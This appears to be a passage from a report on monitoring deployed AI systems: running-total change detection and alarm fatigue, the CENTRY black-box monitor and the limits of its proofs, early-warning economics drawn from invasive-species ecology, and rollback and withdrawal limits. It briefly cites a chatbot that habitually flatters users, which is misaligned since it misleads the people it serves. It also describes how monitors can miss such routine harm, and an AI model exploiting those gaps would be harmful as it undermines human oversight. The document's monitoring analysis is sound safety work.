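The running total detects the doubling almost as fast as a limit of six reports does, with less than a third as many false alarms. It still involves a trade-off, because if the company raises the running total's limit above five, false alarms will be further apart but the doubling will take longer to detect.

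False alarms matter more when a team watches many streams. With 100 streams, a limit of six would produce about 1.7 false alarms a week, and the running total about one every two weeks. If the risk in each stream doubled about once in ten years, only about 10% of the alarms from the limit of six would be real, compared with about 27% from the running total. Staff will probably stop investigating alarms carefully if nine out of ten are false. To prevent this alarm fatigue, a team could use low limits for the few most serious harms and high limits for the rest.

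If use changes, the company has to correct for exposure. In this example, it would subtract 1.5 times the number of reports expected from that week's conversations instead of always subtracting three. Otherwise growth in use alone would eventually set off the alarm. A news story about the harm could also set it off by prompting more people to report old cases, so after an alarm the company should first find out when the reported incidents happened.

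Change detection also misses harm that has occurred at the same rate since release, because that harm is already part of the baseline. A latent risk produces no reports until after it is triggered, so change detection can help people notice harm sooner after it begins but cannot warn them beforehand.

### The CENTRY model

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, review several newer methods that monitor the system's behaviour directly instead of waiting for reports. One, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates the current risk from many machine-generated labels and a few correct ones, while limiting the chance of a false alarm. This could help when correct labels are scarce, as with the missed tumours described earlier. Another, by Hua and colleagues, combines several monitors to catch as many bad outputs as possible within an average budget.

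Banerjee and Raju argue that these methods can show that risk has passed a threshold but not where it comes from. They designed CENTRY to estimate the source as well. It treats the deployed system as a black box and uses only its inputs and outputs. From these it estimates one quickly changing state, which describes the current interaction, and three slowly changing ones, which describe the risks from the system's data, its hardware and its model. It then repeats a cycle:

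1. **Surprise:** compare the latest interaction with the prediction.
2. **Explain:** update the estimates of the hidden states, and turn the three slow ones into risk ratings between 0 and 1.
3. **Learn:** update the predictive model and the policy for responding to risk.
4. **Predict:** forecast the next interaction.

After the second step, CENTRY can also intervene if a rating is too high, for example by blocking a dataset, reducing the available computing power or switching to a safer model.

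Surprise has an exact definition. If CENTRY gave the latest interaction *y* a probability of *p*(*y*), the surprise is

*S* = −ln *p*(*y*)

An interaction with a predicted probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one at 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9. Banerjee and Raju stress that surprise does not measure risk, because unusual interactions can be harmless and harm can be routine. If a chatbot has always flattered its users, a monitor that had learned from its past behaviour would assign low surprise to further flattery. CENTRY therefore bases its interventions on the risk ratings.

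CENTRY can learn what the ratings mean by training on records that link a behaviour to a cause, such as audit or experimental results. A new case stays provisional until there is evidence for both its risk and its cause, so that the model does not train on its own unconfirmed predictions. Banerjee and Raju suggest that these records could also help document near misses in the Global South, which existing incident databases cover poorly.

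The support for CENTRY consists of mathematical proofs and an illustrative example, and its stated contributions include no experiment on a deployed system. The proven results depend on certain assumptions. The main safety guarantee, for instance, requires well-calibrated estimates of the chance that a risk will exceed its limit. Nobody has the data to check that calibration for a condition that has never occurred.

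Another result concerns changing environments, and it shows how much a guarantee can leave open. Over *T* steps, it limits the total amount by which CENTRY's policy falls short of the best policy at each step:

total shortfall ≤ *GD*√*T* + *GP*√*T*

- *D* is the greatest distance between any two available policies.
- *G* limits how quickly the loss can change as the policy changes, so the shortfall in a single step is at most *GD*.
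- *P* is the total distance that the best policy moves over the whole period.

Suppose a trigger makes the best policy jump once, by the full distance *D*. The total shortfall over 10,000 steps is then at most 2*GD* × 100 = 200*GD*, an average of 2% of the maximum per step. But CENTRY could stay within that limit and still use the worst possible policy for the first 200 steps after the trigger. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the result is weaker for abrupt changes and that good average performance does not guarantee safety at every step.

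Many latent risks arise from the people who use an AI system, its external tools or other AI systems. The basic version of CENTRY also has no separate component for these, although Banerjee and Raju say that CENTRY's users could add them. Adding them would still not reveal a risk before it affected behaviour, because a monitor limited to inputs and outputs cannot detect anything until the trigger occurs. CENTRY may eventually help to trace the source of a change, but it cannot replace a list of untested conditions.

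### What early warning buys

Ecologists call the practice of finding new populations and acting before they spread early detection and rapid response. The main argument for it is that delay is expensive when a problem grows. Suppose an AI harm starts at two cases a week and doubles every four weeks. During a reporting delay of 12 weeks it doubles three times, so the weekly number grows eightfold:

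| Reporting delay | Cases per week at the end | Cases during the delay | Cases during the delay without growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 weeks | 16 | 81 | 24 |
| 24 weeks | 128 | 727 | 48 |

A delay of 12 weeks is realistic, since OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the Medicare breach. In this example, reporting after four weeks instead of 12 would allow a response after about 69 fewer cases. If the rate of new cases did not grow, the difference would be only 16 cases. Early warning is therefore most valuable for harms that can spread, such as a method of misuse that people copy from one another.

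The simulations of Willapa Bay suggest that an early response can bring large savings but may achieve little if the effort is below a critical level. Field evidence is harder to interpret, because a small population that a team removes might never have spread.

California's quick campaigns against the medfly probably failed to eradicate it and left survivors too scarce for searchers to find. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to block one user or one harmful prompt and close the case when the reports stop. It is safer to keep searching for some time afterwards, and to decide beforehand how many cases must be checked without finding the harm before declaring success.

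Earlier detection does not always help much. For the spiny water flea, it could have helped only to protect other lakes. On Santa Cruz Island, people already knew about the fennel when they removed the livestock.

Early action can also be unnecessary, because most unusual behaviour in AI systems is probably harmless, as most introduced species are. The first response to a warning should therefore be a step that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as a closer review of the affected cases. Stronger measures should be ready in case the review finds harm.

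### Limits and withdrawal

A company can respond to harm sooner if it writes down in advance which findings lead to which actions and who has the authority to take them. For a hosted system, the options include switching off one tool, returning to an earlier version, sending certain cases to a human or stopping the service.

Utah's pilots already have some limits of this kind. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* explains that every agreement must specify who can use the product, how many people can use it and where. A first test can last at most 12 months, and a company can request at most two 12-month extensions. When the agreement ends, the ordinary rules apply again, so the special permission lapses without proof of harm. Nolla Health's published targets govern the move to a looser stage. They could also trigger a return to a stricter one, so that a serious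 adverse event in the third stage would bring back the review of every prescription.

Withdrawing a system can also do harm, especially if people have come to depend on it. A clinic might turn off its colonoscopy tool because of a fault and then find that its doctors now detect fewer growths without it. If the clinic schedules some days without the tool, it can measure this effect and give the doctors practice. Patients examined on those days may lose some of the tool's benefit, so the clinic has to weigh that loss against being prepared for a shutdown.

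Most of these measures do not work for an open-weight model, so the developer's most effective decision comes before release. After release, the developer can still watch for triggers, such as a new tool that gives the model a dangerous ability, and warn those who might be affected. A hospital or a software company could then strengthen its own defences.

A developer can offer the model as a hosted service first and release its parameters later. During the hosted period, the developer can count incidents, search the logs and see how people try to get around the safeguards. It can also test what the model does with its safeguards removed and with the best tools available. Waiting would delay the benefits for researchers and businesses that need their own copy. It would also leave some conditions untested, because people with private copies may behave differently from users of a hosted service,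 and the developer cannot test the model with tools that do not exist yet.
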